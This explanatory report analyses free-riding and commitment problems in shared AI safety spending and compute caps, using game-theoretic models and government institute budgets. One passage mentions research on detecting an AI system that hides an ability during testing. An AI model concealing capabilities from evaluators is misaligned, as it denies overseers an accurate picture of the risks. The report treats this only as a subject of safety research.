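# Free-riding and commitment in shared AI safety spending and compute limits

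## What do states and firms share when they share AI oversight?

In shared AI oversight, several states or companies jointly pay for checks on advanced AI systems or accept common limits on how they build them. Such groups face two problems that economists have long studied elsewhere, for instance in monetary unions. The first is free-riding, in which a member leaves the cost to the others. The second is a failure of commitment, in which the authority acting for the group announces a strict rule but later drops it because enforcing it would then do more harm than good. Members who expect this have less reason to be careful. Both problems affect whether a group should bind its members with limits, such as a minimum level of safety spending or a cap on computing power.

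Suppose ten states of similar size are each home to companies that build advanced AI systems. They jointly fund one body that tests new systems before release. They also share the harm if a system from any one of them goes badly wrong, for example by breaking into the networks behind power grids and payments. The damage spreads roughly equally across all ten, so the state where the accident begins bears only about a tenth of it. Real damage is unlikely to divide so evenly.

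Each of the ten states is a member. The testing body is their common body, meaning the authority, fund or regulator that acts for all members. Here it employs the inspectors and decides whether a system may go on sale. Firms can be members too, and ten AI companies that paid for one test laboratory would face much the same incentives. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a firm bears the cost of a safety measure it adopts but cannot capture all of the benefit. Unlike the ten states, though, firms are subject to a government that can compel them.

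### Four things a group may share

The ten states might share research results, testing and enforcement, a rescue fund, or a total allowance of computing power. These differ in whether they are rivalrous and whether they are excludable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a good as rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if people can be kept from using it. A public good is neither. The usual example is national defence, and the example in the ten-state case is the lower risk of an accident, which every state enjoys whether or not it paid. Food and clothing are private goods because they are rivalrous and excludable. A film in a cinema is a club good because the cinema can turn people away, but one person's viewing doesn't leave less for others. Fish stocks are a common resource because anyone can take from them and each catch leaves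 less.

Research results come closest to being a public good. If the common body finds a reliable way to detect that an AI system is hiding an ability during tests, all ten states can use the method, and once it is published, so can states that never joined. The encyclopedia classes the idea of a steam engine as a public good, but not any particular steam engine, and the same distinction applies to a testing method and the machines that run it. However, Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety research often overlaps with work on more capable systems. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what goes on inside a model, can help inspectors but can also help developers build stronger systems. A state that regards another member as a rival may therefore withhold such results.

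Testing and enforcement are only partly rivalrous. An inspector who spends a month on one state's system cannot spend that month on another's, but the protection this work produces is non-rivalrous. Blomquist and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the inputs to safety work (computing equipment, money, skilled people), which are rivalrous and excludable, and the resulting knowledge, which is often neither. They also note that some goods depend on the weakest contributor. Unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, so excellent testing in nine of the ten states does not make up for a tenth that skips it. Research does not depend on the weakest contributor in this way, because a breakthrough only has to happen once.

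A rescue fund holds money, equipment and emergency staff, which the common body uses to help a member that has taken too little care. The money is rivalrous, because a sum spent on one of the ten states can't be spent on the other nine. It is less clear whether the fund is excludable. The ten can agree that a state that skipped its inspections gets nothing, but if nobody contains an accident there, it goes on to hurt the other nine, which gives them a strong reason to pay anyway. In practice the fund may therefore work like a fish stock, because members can't stop one another from drawing it down.

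Under a total allowance of computing power, the ten states agree on a combined amount for AI development and divide it among themselves. Each share is rivalrous, and it is also excludable if someone can check how much each state uses. Without checks, the allowance becomes another common resource that each state can overuse. The lower risk from staying within the total is still a public good, both for the ten and for states outside the group.

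These labels can change with technology. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology gave broadcasters an easy way to shut out listeners who did not pay. A cheap and reliable way to monitor chips would similarly make it easier to exclude states and firms from a shared allowance.

### Why governments look at compute

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, and developers measure it by counting arithmetic operations.

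The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that using more computing power in a model's initial training still improves its capabilities. It also found large gains, especially in mathematics, software engineering and science, from using more computing power when models generate answers.

What makes compute attractive to governments is that it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that the other ingredients of AI lack:

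- Large installations are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 chips of the kind in use when the paper appeared draws more than 25 megawatts, before anyone counts the cooling.
- Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if need be by unplugging it.
- Chips have measurable specifications, so a regulator can count them and add up what they can do.
- Only a few companies in the world carry out several of the steps in making them.

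Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, and researchers' skill is hard to measure. A government would therefore struggle to subsidise or cap good ideas, but it can do both with compute. It can help pay for a chip factory or for researchers' time on cloud machines, and it can limit how many operations a developer may use.

The advantage is relative, since a state could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and training spread across many smaller sites would be harder to spot. An inspector who finds a data centre still needs reports from the owner to know what its machines are computing. Compute is also only a rough proxy for what a system can do. As algorithms improve, developers get more out of the same number of operations, so a cap that is strict when the ten states sign it will loosen over the years unless they revise it.

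### Spillovers, free-riding and broken promises

A spillover is a harm or benefit that one member's choice causes for the others. If one of the ten states lets a company release an untested system, the nine-tenths of the expected damage that falls abroad is a spillover.

Free-riding means contributing less than the group needs because others bear most of the harm from one's own shortfall. In a group of ten, a state that halves its inspectorate keeps the whole saving and bears only a tenth of the added risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which members may have this incentive: what each member gets depends mainly on what the others contribute; its own contribution probably costs it more than it gets back; and its decision has little effect on what the others do. The last condition is doubtful with ten governments, because they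 can watch each other, and a cut by one may well prompt cuts by the rest that hurt the state that cut first. If all ten cut so deeply that testing stops, strictly speaking nobody is free-riding, because nobody is contributing anything for the others to benefit from, but the incentive that led them to cut is the same.

Commitment is the ability to bind oneself now to a future action, even if breaking the promise later becomes attractive. The testing body would have this ability if its founding treaty left no legal way to approve an untested system, however hard a member pleaded.

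A body faces time inconsistency when the best policy for it to announce in advance is no longer its best policy once members have acted. The testing body faces this problem if it benefits from announcing that it won't rescue careless states, but is better off paying for a rescue after an accident.

The idea comes from macroeconomics. *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and people would stay away if they were sure it would never pay for dams and levees. But they know the government will protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the government then builds the levees. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), a summary of the work for which Kydland and Prescott won the economics prize, stresses that this result does not depend on policymakers wanting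 something different from what citizens want. The policymakers' situation changes once people have built, because an announcement can no longer influence where they live.

### Direct free-riding and the commitment problem

Two separate problems can make one of the ten states careless, and outsiders can easily confuse them because both look like low effort.

In direct free-riding, one member's low effort harms the others without anyone else having to act, and this can happen even if the members share no common body. If a state cuts its inspectors, its companies release systems with more undetected faults, and an accident that harms all ten members becomes more likely. The state weighs its saving against only its own tenth of the extra harm. Blomquist and colleagues describe this problem when they write that nations, companies and research institutions may underinvest in safety because they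 benefit from what others spend.

In the commitment problem, one state's carelessness harms the others through the common body. Suppose the ten states declare that the rescue fund will pay nothing to a state that has kept no emergency staff and no backup systems of its own. One state goes without them anyway and then has an accident. Refusing help would not undo the state's carelessness, and it would leave the population unprotected and the accident free to spread, so the common body pays. The careless state covers only about a tenth of the bill through its contributions. A government that foresees this has less reason to spend money on backup systems, and the other nine governments can reason the same way.

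A rescue can take the form of an exemption from a rule instead of money. Suppose the common body bars hospitals from using any AI system it has not tested. A company in one state installs its system in hundreds of hospitals before the test is finished, and by the time the inspectors object, switching it off would endanger patients. The common body grants an exemption. Other companies see this and have less reason to wait for their own tests.

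If the common body's word were completely reliable, only one of the two problems would remain. Every state would know that the fund would refuse careless members, so none could save on backup systems in the hope of a rescue, and the commitment problem would disappear. Direct free-riding would remain, because the state that cut its inspectors would still pass nine-tenths of the risk to the others. *On the Desirability of Fiscal Constraints in a Monetary Union* (Chari and Kehoe, 2004) separates the problems this way for countries that share a central bank, and *Time Inconsistency and Free-Riding in a Monetary Union* (Kehoe and Chari, 2008) extends the argument to bank regulation, which is somewhat nearer to safety oversight. Neither paper is about AI, so the example of ten states and a testing body is an analogy, and it holds only to the extent that an AI regulator is under pressure to give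 way after the fact.

A single decision can also belong to both problems. When a state dismisses its emergency staff, it raises both the chance that an accident will spread to its neighbours and the chance that the state will make a larger claim on the fund. An observer who sees only that the state spends little cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from each problem without knowing what the government expects the common body to do.

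### Safety floors and compute caps

A national limit is a binding ceiling or floor on what each member does. One kind is a safety floor, which is the least a member must spend on safety. The ten states would have one if their treaty required every member to employ a minimum number of inspectors. A second kind is a compute cap, which is the most computing power a member may use for AI development. If the ten states also have a total allowance, each cap is a member's share of it. A third kind is a ceiling on the subsidies a state may pay its AI industry.

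Safety floors and compute caps require different sacrifices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free-riding distinguishes between giving up resources to produce something, as military volunteers do, and holding back to reduce a harm, as people do when they limit pollution. A safety floor is the first kind of sacrifice, because the state has to pay for people and tests that it might otherwise do without. A compute cap is closer to the second. It need not cost the state much public money, but the state gives up whatever its developers could have built with the extra computing power, including things that would have been useful and harmless.

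Floors on safety spending and caps on compute cannot replace each other. A state can meet a generous floor and still let its companies train ever larger systems, or stay under its cap without testing anything. Spending is also easy to relabel. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which developers present advances in capability as advances in safety, and some work, such as making a system more reliable, does serve both purposes. An inspector who checks a floor therefore has to judge what the money bought. A cap is easier to check because chips can be counted, but it controls risk only to the extent that the number of operations used to train a system predicts how dangerous it is.

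The two limits would also constrain different members. A spending floor would require more only from states that now spend less than the minimum. A compute cap would restrict the states with the largest data centres and leave those with few chips unaffected, so some of the ten would probably welcome one limit and resist the other.

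## Why does a group spend too little on shared safety?

In a simple model of the problem the ten states face, each state spends s units on safety. Every unit protects all ten equally, so each state gains S, the total that the ten spend. Each state also loses s²/2 from its own spending. Each further unit adds more to this loss than the last, because the money has to come out of something the state values more highly. A state's welfare is then S − s²/2. The numbers are invented, and real states, unlike these ten, are not identical.

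An extra unit is always worth 1 to the state that pays for it and costs that state about s, so a state acting alone stops at s = 1. When all ten states do this, the total is 10 and each state's welfare is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. This is the noncooperative outcome, in which each state chooses what is best for itself, given the others' choices.

The same unit is worth 10 to the group as a whole. If the ten states chose to maximise their total welfare, each would choose s = 10. The total would be 100, and each state would bear a cost of 50 and have a welfare of 50. Every state would be more than five times better off in this cooperative outcome.

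An agreement to spend 10 each does not hold by itself, though. If one state drops from 10 to 1 while the other nine stay at 10, the total falls only to 91, and that state's own cost falls from 50 to 0.5. Its welfare rises to 90.5, while each of the other nine falls to 41. Mistrust is not the cause, because spending 1 is best for a state whether it is certain the others will spend 10 or certain they will spend nothing. Reassurance therefore can't change the result unless a state that breaks its word suffers for it.

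### How large can a voluntary agreement get?

The ten states could sign a treaty, but no world government can make them join or keep it. Environmental economists have worked on this problem for decades. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied what countries can achieve by treaty without a third party to enforce it. Such a treaty lasts only if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. The same test applies to the ten states, though the numbers below are not Barrett's.

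Suppose k of the 10 states agree to maximise their joint welfare and the rest act alone. An extra unit of spending is worth k to the signatories together, so each signatory spends k, while each outsider still spends 1. Total spending is k² + (10 − k). A signatory's welfare is that total minus k²/2, and an outsider's is the total minus 0.5.

| Signatories (each spends this many units) | Welfare of a signatory | Welfare of an outsider | Welfare of a signatory that leaves |
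|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | none left | 81.5 |

A state that leaves the group cuts its own spending from k to 1. Each of the k − 1 remaining states also cuts its spending by one unit, because it has one fewer state's benefit to count. The leaver saves (k² − 1)/2 but loses 2(k − 1) in benefit, the amount by which total spending falls. In a group of three, the saving and the loss are both 4, so a state has no reason to leave. In any larger group the saving is greater than the loss. In a group of four, for example, the leaver saves 7.5 and loses 6, so it leaves.

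The largest group that nobody wants to leave therefore has three members. Each member gets 11.5, and each of the seven that refused to sign gets 15.5. Total spending rises from 10 to 16, compared with 100 under full cooperation.

With fifty states, the largest stable group would still have three members, because the number of states cancels out of this calculation. The group would raise the total from 50 to 56, whereas full cooperation would raise it to 2,500. This fits Barrett's conclusion that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. The figure of three depends on the cost and benefit curves in the example.

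The ten could threaten to go back to spending 1 if one state leaves, but the threat would not be credible. A state that believed it would stay, since it would get 50 inside and 9.5 outside. But once a state has left, the remaining nine get 41.5 each if they carry on without it and only 9.5 if they carry out the threat, and the state thinking of leaving knows this. Barrett's second model, in which countries meet repeatedly, excludes such threats by allowing only punishments that the members would not prefer to renegotiate when the time comes. In that model too, treaties can do little.

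The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, cites a 1991 count of more than 140 environmental treaties, excluding bilateral ones. This isn't strong evidence against the model, because the count would also include a three-state treaty that adds 6 units. The count doesn't measure how much more the signatories do than they would have done without a treaty, which is what matters.

A treaty can also fail because signatories remain in it but cheat, like the state that drops from 10 to 1 while the others carry on. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate agreement must enforce both participation and compliance. He considers using trade restrictions to do this, but warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

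### When one member decides the result

So far, every unit of safety spending has counted the same, whoever paid for it. But some kinds of safety depend only on the lowest contribution, and others only on the highest, which changes the incentives a good deal.

Suppose first that protection depends on the lowest spender, so that each of the ten states gains ten times whatever that state spends. If all spend 10, each has 50 as before, and if all spend 1, each has 9.5. But a state that now drops from 10 to 1 lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, and gets 9.5 instead of the 90.5 it got by free-riding, so no state wants to drop. Getting all ten up to 10 is difficult, because a state that spends 10 while even one other spends 1 gains 10 at a cost of 50, and ends up with −40. If the states expect little from one another, they can keep spending 1 and getting 9.5 indefinitely.

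Economists call this a coordination problem because there are several stable outcomes and each member wants to do what it expects the others to do. Reassurance helps here, unlike in the total-effort case, because an inspection that convinces each state that the other nine are at 10 is enough to keep it at 10. Money may help too. If safety work cost one poor state five times as much as it cost the others, that state would stop at 2 and hold everyone at that level, so the other nine would gain by paying for part of its inspectorate.

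Blomquist and colleagues put basic safety capabilities and monitoring in this class and compare them to disease surveillance. Guarding the files of a dangerous model seems to fit too, because a thief needs only one badly protected copy.

At the other extreme, shared safety depends on the best single effort. Suppose a reliable method of aligning AI systems, or making them pursue the goals their developers intend, would cost 30 to develop and be worth 40 to each of ten states once published. Any one state would rather pay than go without, since it would still come out 10 ahead, but it would prefer that another state paid, which would leave it 40 ahead. If the states cannot talk and each decides at random, with odds that make paying and waiting equally attractive, each pays only about 3 percent of the time, and nobody pays nearly three-quarters of the time. Governments can talk, so they would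 more likely delay the method than lose it altogether. If the method cost 60, no state would develop it alone, but splitting the cost into ten shares of 6 would leave each state 34 ahead.

AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, put the technical problems of aligning and controlling a superintelligence in this class, alongside defence against asteroids. It took the classification from Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* and expected that, without a race between governments, at least one would seriously attempt the work. The essay assumed that governments would lead AI development, but companies lead it now. Blomquist and colleagues give more specific candidates, such as breakthroughs in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. Publishing such a method may not be enough. If a single developer that ignores it can still cause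 a disaster, safety depends first on the best effort to find the method and then on whether the weakest member uses it.

It is harder to say which safety measures depend on total effort. Blomquist and colleagues put the joint development of standards for safety assessments in this category, arguing that developers could otherwise move to wherever the rules are lightest. Barrett's classification, as reproduced by AI Impacts, puts standards in a separate class, where countries gain by doing the same thing and nobody has to enforce it. Each view seems right for a different part of a standard. Once the ten states have agreed on a format for test reports, none gains by using another. But a state can free-ride by making its tests lenient, which attracts companies and passes much of the risk to its neighbours.

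Barrett's list also has a class for mutual restraint, such as the non-use of nuclear weapons, and this kind of restraint is hard to enforce. A compute cap belongs in this class, as does the AI Impacts example of a country that could build a superintelligence but refrains from keeping its benefits for itself.

### Why large members tend to pay more

States also differ in size. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) predicted that an alliance would spend too little on its common defence and that its larger members would pay more than their share. They define a large member as one that places a high absolute value on the common good, usually a state with a big economy.

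Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two imaginary countries. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy a lot of defence and Little Atlantis would buy a little. Once they are allies, each benefits from what the other buys. Big Atlantis still wants its usual amount, and once that is in place, one more unit is worth less to Little Atlantis than it costs. In the simplest version of the theory, Little Atlantis therefore buys nothing. This differs from the model with ten states, where a unit is worth 1 however many others exist. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, later units are worth less, so a member cuts back when its allies do more. Free protection also leaves a country richer, and it may spend some of the gain on defence, which makes the imbalance milder but does not remove it.

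They tested the prediction on the fourteen NATO members they had figures for in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. The correlation between countries' ranks by size of economy and by share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. This correlation is statistically significant but allows for exceptions. Some of what the United States spent also had little to do with defending Europe.

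Portugal was the most striking exception. It had the second-smallest economy of the fourteen but spent 7.7 percent, more than any other member except the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser cite the Portuguese troops sent to suppress Angola's independence movement as an example of forces that serve a purely national purpose. Such national benefits give a country its own reason to spend, which reduces both the shortfall and the imbalance. Olson and Zeckhauser draw the odd conclusion that allies who distrust each other may end up with larger forces, because each arms partly against the others.

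The large member gains little by threatening to withdraw. It loses the most if the common effort collapses, so its allies don't believe the threat. Even if it persuaded a small ally to contribute more, that ally could add only a little. Looking back on the paper, Zeckhauser sees the same pattern in the oil cartel OPEC, where Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts in output to keep prices up.

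For shared AI safety, the theory predicts that the states with the most to lose will pay a larger percentage of their income than the rest, though actual budgets may differ. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might supply much of the world's AI safety by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests. They add that great powers acting alone may also speed up a race between them, which would undo part of the benefit.

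Safety work that also makes AI systems more capable, such as some methods for overseeing them at scale, is similar to Portugal's troops. Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox", and note that some safety measures need very capable systems to work at all. In the ten-state model, if each unit of safety work also gave the state that paid for it a private gain of 3, that state would spend 4 units instead of 1. But if the extra capability endangered the other nine states, they might prefer that it spend less.

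Blomquist and colleagues consider some safety work separable from capability, including tests for safety properties, incident response procedures, and shutdown mechanisms. This work gives a state little private advantage, so free-riding is likely to reduce spending on it the most. It is also the work that states could most safely share.

Olson and Zeckhauser argue that an alliance would spend the right amount if its members split the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as they split the benefit. For the ten states, that means each pays a tenth of everyone's safety costs. If all spend 10, each pays 50 and has a welfare of 50. If one state cuts its spending to 1, it still has to pay a tenth of the others' costs and its welfare falls to about 46, so it has no reason to make the cut. The arrangement works only if someone can verify what each state spent and if states cannot avoid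 paying by leaving.

### AI providers and their customers

Unlike the ten states, firms can charge one another for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, which build it into their services. In the paper's example, these businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. An agency whose chatbot does this suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine.

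The provider and the agencies can each make the model safer, for instance by training it on more examples of safe behaviour. The provider's work helps every agency, while an agency's work on its own version helps only that agency. The provider chooses its safety spending first and then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies then decide how much safety spending to add, and compete for customers.

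In this model, an agency tops up what the provider has supplied to reach a target level of safety. If the target is 100 and the provider's work is worth 40, the agency adds 60. If the provider raises its part to 70, the agency adds only 30. The agencies free-ride on the provider in this sense, but they never cut by more than the provider adds, so total safety does not fall. It rises only when the provider supplies more than 100 on its own.

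Competition instead pushes the agencies to invest more. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. That gain is partly the rivals' loss, so each agency generally invests more than would maximise the industry's total profits.

The provider may invest too little because it recovers only part of the value of its work through fees. Tsoy finds that the agencies face a collective-action problem, since together they would gain by paying the provider to do more, but each bargains only over its own fee.

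Investment tends to rise with the size of the market, the provider's bargaining power, and how much safety work reduces the cost of accidents. Flat subscriptions lead the provider to invest more than fees that rise with use do. A government can increase fines, which raises investment but lowers profits. It can also subsidise safety work, but the money has to go to the agencies while they are still topping up and to the provider once they have stopped.

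Minimum safety levels never reduce total safety in Tsoy's model, but weak rules could backfire in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues. A minimum for the provider alone can merely shift the work from the agencies to the provider, and a very strict minimum may drive the provider out of the market. If the government moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, investment doesn't change, because the provider adds the cost to its fees.

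These results are theoretical and assume identical agencies and perfect enforcement. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice. This omission matters for the ten states because fees can pass on to the provider only the harm that its customers bear, and when an AI system damages a power grid abroad, most of the victims are not customers of any provider.

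### One developer's accident, everyone's reputation

Firms can also hurt each other without trading. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI developers share a reputation, which one careless developer could ruin for all of them. Trout recommends a form of compulsory insurance and works for a company that sells AI insurance, which creates a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument can be judged separately from that interest.

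The precedent is nuclear power, where the public and regulators turned against the whole American industry after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. The industry had realised that its members were "hostages of each other". Trout thinks an AI accident on a similar scale could bring on a new "AI winter", a long collapse of investment and interest in the technology. Competitors would bear most of the resulting losses, while a developer that spends too little on safety keeps all the money it saves.

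The arithmetic here is closer to that of a total-effort problem than to that of the weakest-member problem it resembles. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing such an accident, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent. If a single developer lets its own risk rise to 5 percent, the figure becomes 13.2 percent, and all ten bear the added risk. The problem is still partly a weakest-member one, because a developer's care is worth less when the others are careless. A developer that cuts its own risk from 5 to 1 percent lowers the industry's risk by 3.7 percentage points if the other nine are at 1 percent, but by only 2.5 points if they are at 5 percent.

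The argument is weaker for everyday faults. Trout notes that benchmarks and reviews already let consumers compare the reliability of products, so a firm with a poor product mostly damages its own reputation. Even after a disaster, the firm responsible would probably suffer more than its rivals. Trout bases the case on nuclear power because there had not yet been an AI accident of this kind to learn from.

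A group can spend too little on safety even when none of its members is selfish. Trout also points to the unilateralist's curse: when many well-meaning actors can each take a risky step alone, the one that most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe and releasing it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40 percent. Sharing test results before release might reduce this risk, but fines would do little, because a developer that believes its system is safe does not expect to pay them.

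The American nuclear industry responded to Three Mile Island by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and uses the inspections when it sets premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself, but stresses that the federal regulator could still revoke a plant's licence when pressure from other operators failed.

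## Do present AI safety budgets show free-riding?

Governments spend little on AI safety, and some spend far less than others. Free-riding would produce this pattern, but so would doubt about the danger, a shortage of people to hire, or a belief that AI companies will do the work themselves. The size of the budgets therefore does not establish free-riding. Better evidence would come from which kinds of safety work get the money, and how spending changes when other countries spend more or the danger looks greater.

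### What governments pay for their institutes

Several governments now run AI safety institutes, which study advanced AI systems and test them for dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute was founded in 2023 and has become a model for others. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, but does not specify the period this covers.

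The government's own plans show less. DSIT (2025), the ministry that houses the institute, set aside £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four, a total of £306 million. The other £54 million may be money from before 2025, but that is a guess. DSIT intended the £60 million a year to maintain current operations, so the plan was to cut funding slightly after the first year and then hold it flat, with no allowance for inflation.

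That changed in October 2026, when HM Treasury, the finance ministry, announced another £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This can't explain the newspaper's figure of £360 million, which appeared in May, even though adding it to DSIT's £240 million for the four years gives the same total. HM Treasury doesn't say what period the new money covers. If it were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's budget would rise to £100 million a year.

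The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because the exact need could not yet be known. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by mid-November 2026. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

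Australia announced its AI safety institute in November 2025, with A$30 million over four years. This figure comes from an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, which argues for up to A$100 million a year and puts British funding at 16 times Australia's. The ratio matches DSIT's £240 million over four years if a pound buys about two Australian dollars.

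The Canadian government announced C$50 million for its own institute in April 2024. When it launched the institute that November, it said this sum was the initial budget for five years.

| Country | Budget | Period | Per year | Per year in US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m | about $80m | DSIT |
| UK, added in October 2026 | £120m | not stated | unknown | unknown | HM Treasury |
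| US | $10m | fiscal 2026 | $10m | $10m | FedScoop |
| Australia | A$30m | four years | A$7.5m | about $5m | Pearls and Irritations |
| Canada | C$50m | five years | C$10m | about $7m | Canadian government |

The dollar figure for Britain uses the exchange rate in The New York Times, and the Australian figure is a sixteenth of the British one. The Canadian figure uses a rate of about 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar. On these numbers, Britain spends eight times as much as the United States, even before the October increase. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six, perhaps because it uses a different year or definition. It adds that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American one.

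China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, but The New York Times gives no budgets for them. The EU's AI Office would be hard to compare with the British institute, because it also enforces EU law and the British institute has no regulatory power. Four countries are too few to show how spending varies with a country's size.

### The Alignment Project

Free-riding should be easier to see when several parties pay into one fund and outsiders can use the results. The clearest example of such a fund is the Alignment Project, through which the British institute gives grants for alignment research.

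The fund started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026, new backers and further contributions brought it to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. Canada's institute pledged C$1 million, between 3 and 4 percent of the fund's C$29 million total at the time, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

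The announcements give no amounts for the other backers. The AI Security Institute lists sixteen backers, including itself. The others include two British public funding bodies, Australia's institute, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic and venture funds. Four are American AI or cloud companies. Neither the US government nor Google is a backer, although a Google DeepMind researcher sits on the fund's advisory board.

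The AI Security Institute runs the selection and set out its timetable in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025). Researchers had six weeks to submit a short proposal, and the institute had one week to choose among them. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full application with the help of a research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full applications. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some projects also get computing time. One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues, who study how rules and incentives might keep AI systems under control.

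The institute's descriptions of the fund mention no obligation for backers to contribute again, so each round depends on new decisions to give. A backer that stops can still read whatever the researchers publish.

No second round had opened by August 2026, though the UK government had promised one for that summer in February's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Applications were closed on the fund's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute thought it unlikely that it would run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Backers may have declined to fund a second round, or the staff may have been busy with the first 60 projects.

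The fund's growth is weak evidence against one version of free-riding. In Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, a member cuts back when its allies do more, yet £12 million arrived after others had already put in £15 million. The evidence is weak because ministers announced the new backers by name at an international summit, so contributing also brought good publicity. In the ten-state model, a free-rider doesn't react to the others' spending at all, so the order of the contributions doesn't count against that version.

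A larger pool of shared resources will mainly support biosecurity rather than research on whether AI systems themselves are safe. Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. A company with spare computing capacity can provide such credits for less than their face value.

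### Why a small share of AI spending proves little

The British government set aside £2 billion for its AI plan in 2025, of which £240 million, or 12 percent, went to the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Much of the rest pays to promote AI, including by expanding public computing capacity for research twentyfold.

A low percentage does not by itself show that safety gets too little, because the figure depends heavily on what the safety budget is compared with. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* reports that Britain's main research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. The institute's budget is 15 percent of that sum, but it would be a far smaller percentage of private investment. Data centres also cost far more than testers, so a country could spend a tiny share on safety and still employ every tester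 it could use.

Whether present budgets show free-riding depends on how much harm the next pound of safety work would prevent. In the ten-state model, suppose an observer sees each state spending 1 unit. If a unit is worth 1 to every state, as before, the group should be spending 10 each, and free-riding accounts for the difference. But if a unit were worth only 0.1 to every state, the group's best level would be 1 each. The states would then be cooperating perfectly, since a state acting alone would have stopped at 0.1. The budgets are the same in both cases, so the observer can't tell which case it is without knowing what the safety is worth.

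### Paying for what one can keep

Britain may be spending more than a free-rider would because it gets early access to models that other countries don't. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because the model could find and exploit security flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test it. The Australian opinion piece attributes this kind of early access to the institute's funding, and argues that strong oversight also attracts testing and compliance business. Its author complains that Australia had no such opportunity.

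If this is right, some of Britain's spending resembles Portugal's spending on troops for Angola. Such private benefits can hide free-riding, because a country may spend generously on the work that benefits it privately and still neglect the rest.

However, there is little evidence that a larger budget secures access. Australia was still setting up its institute when Mythos appeared, so more money might not have helped in time. The American centre tests leading models with about an eighth of the British budget, probably because the developers are in the United States. Still, the benefits of the British work are partly excludable, because the institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies.

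One test for free-riding is therefore whether governments favour work whose benefits stay at home. Britain's October 2026 budget offers some evidence that they do. It includes more than £415 million for AI security, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by techUK, a trade association that had lobbied for more money for the institute. The institute gets £120 million, or 29 percent. Another £130 million goes to cyber defence and finding weak points in British infrastructure, and £165 million goes to biosecurity, which helps other countries to the extent that it stops an outbreak from spreading.

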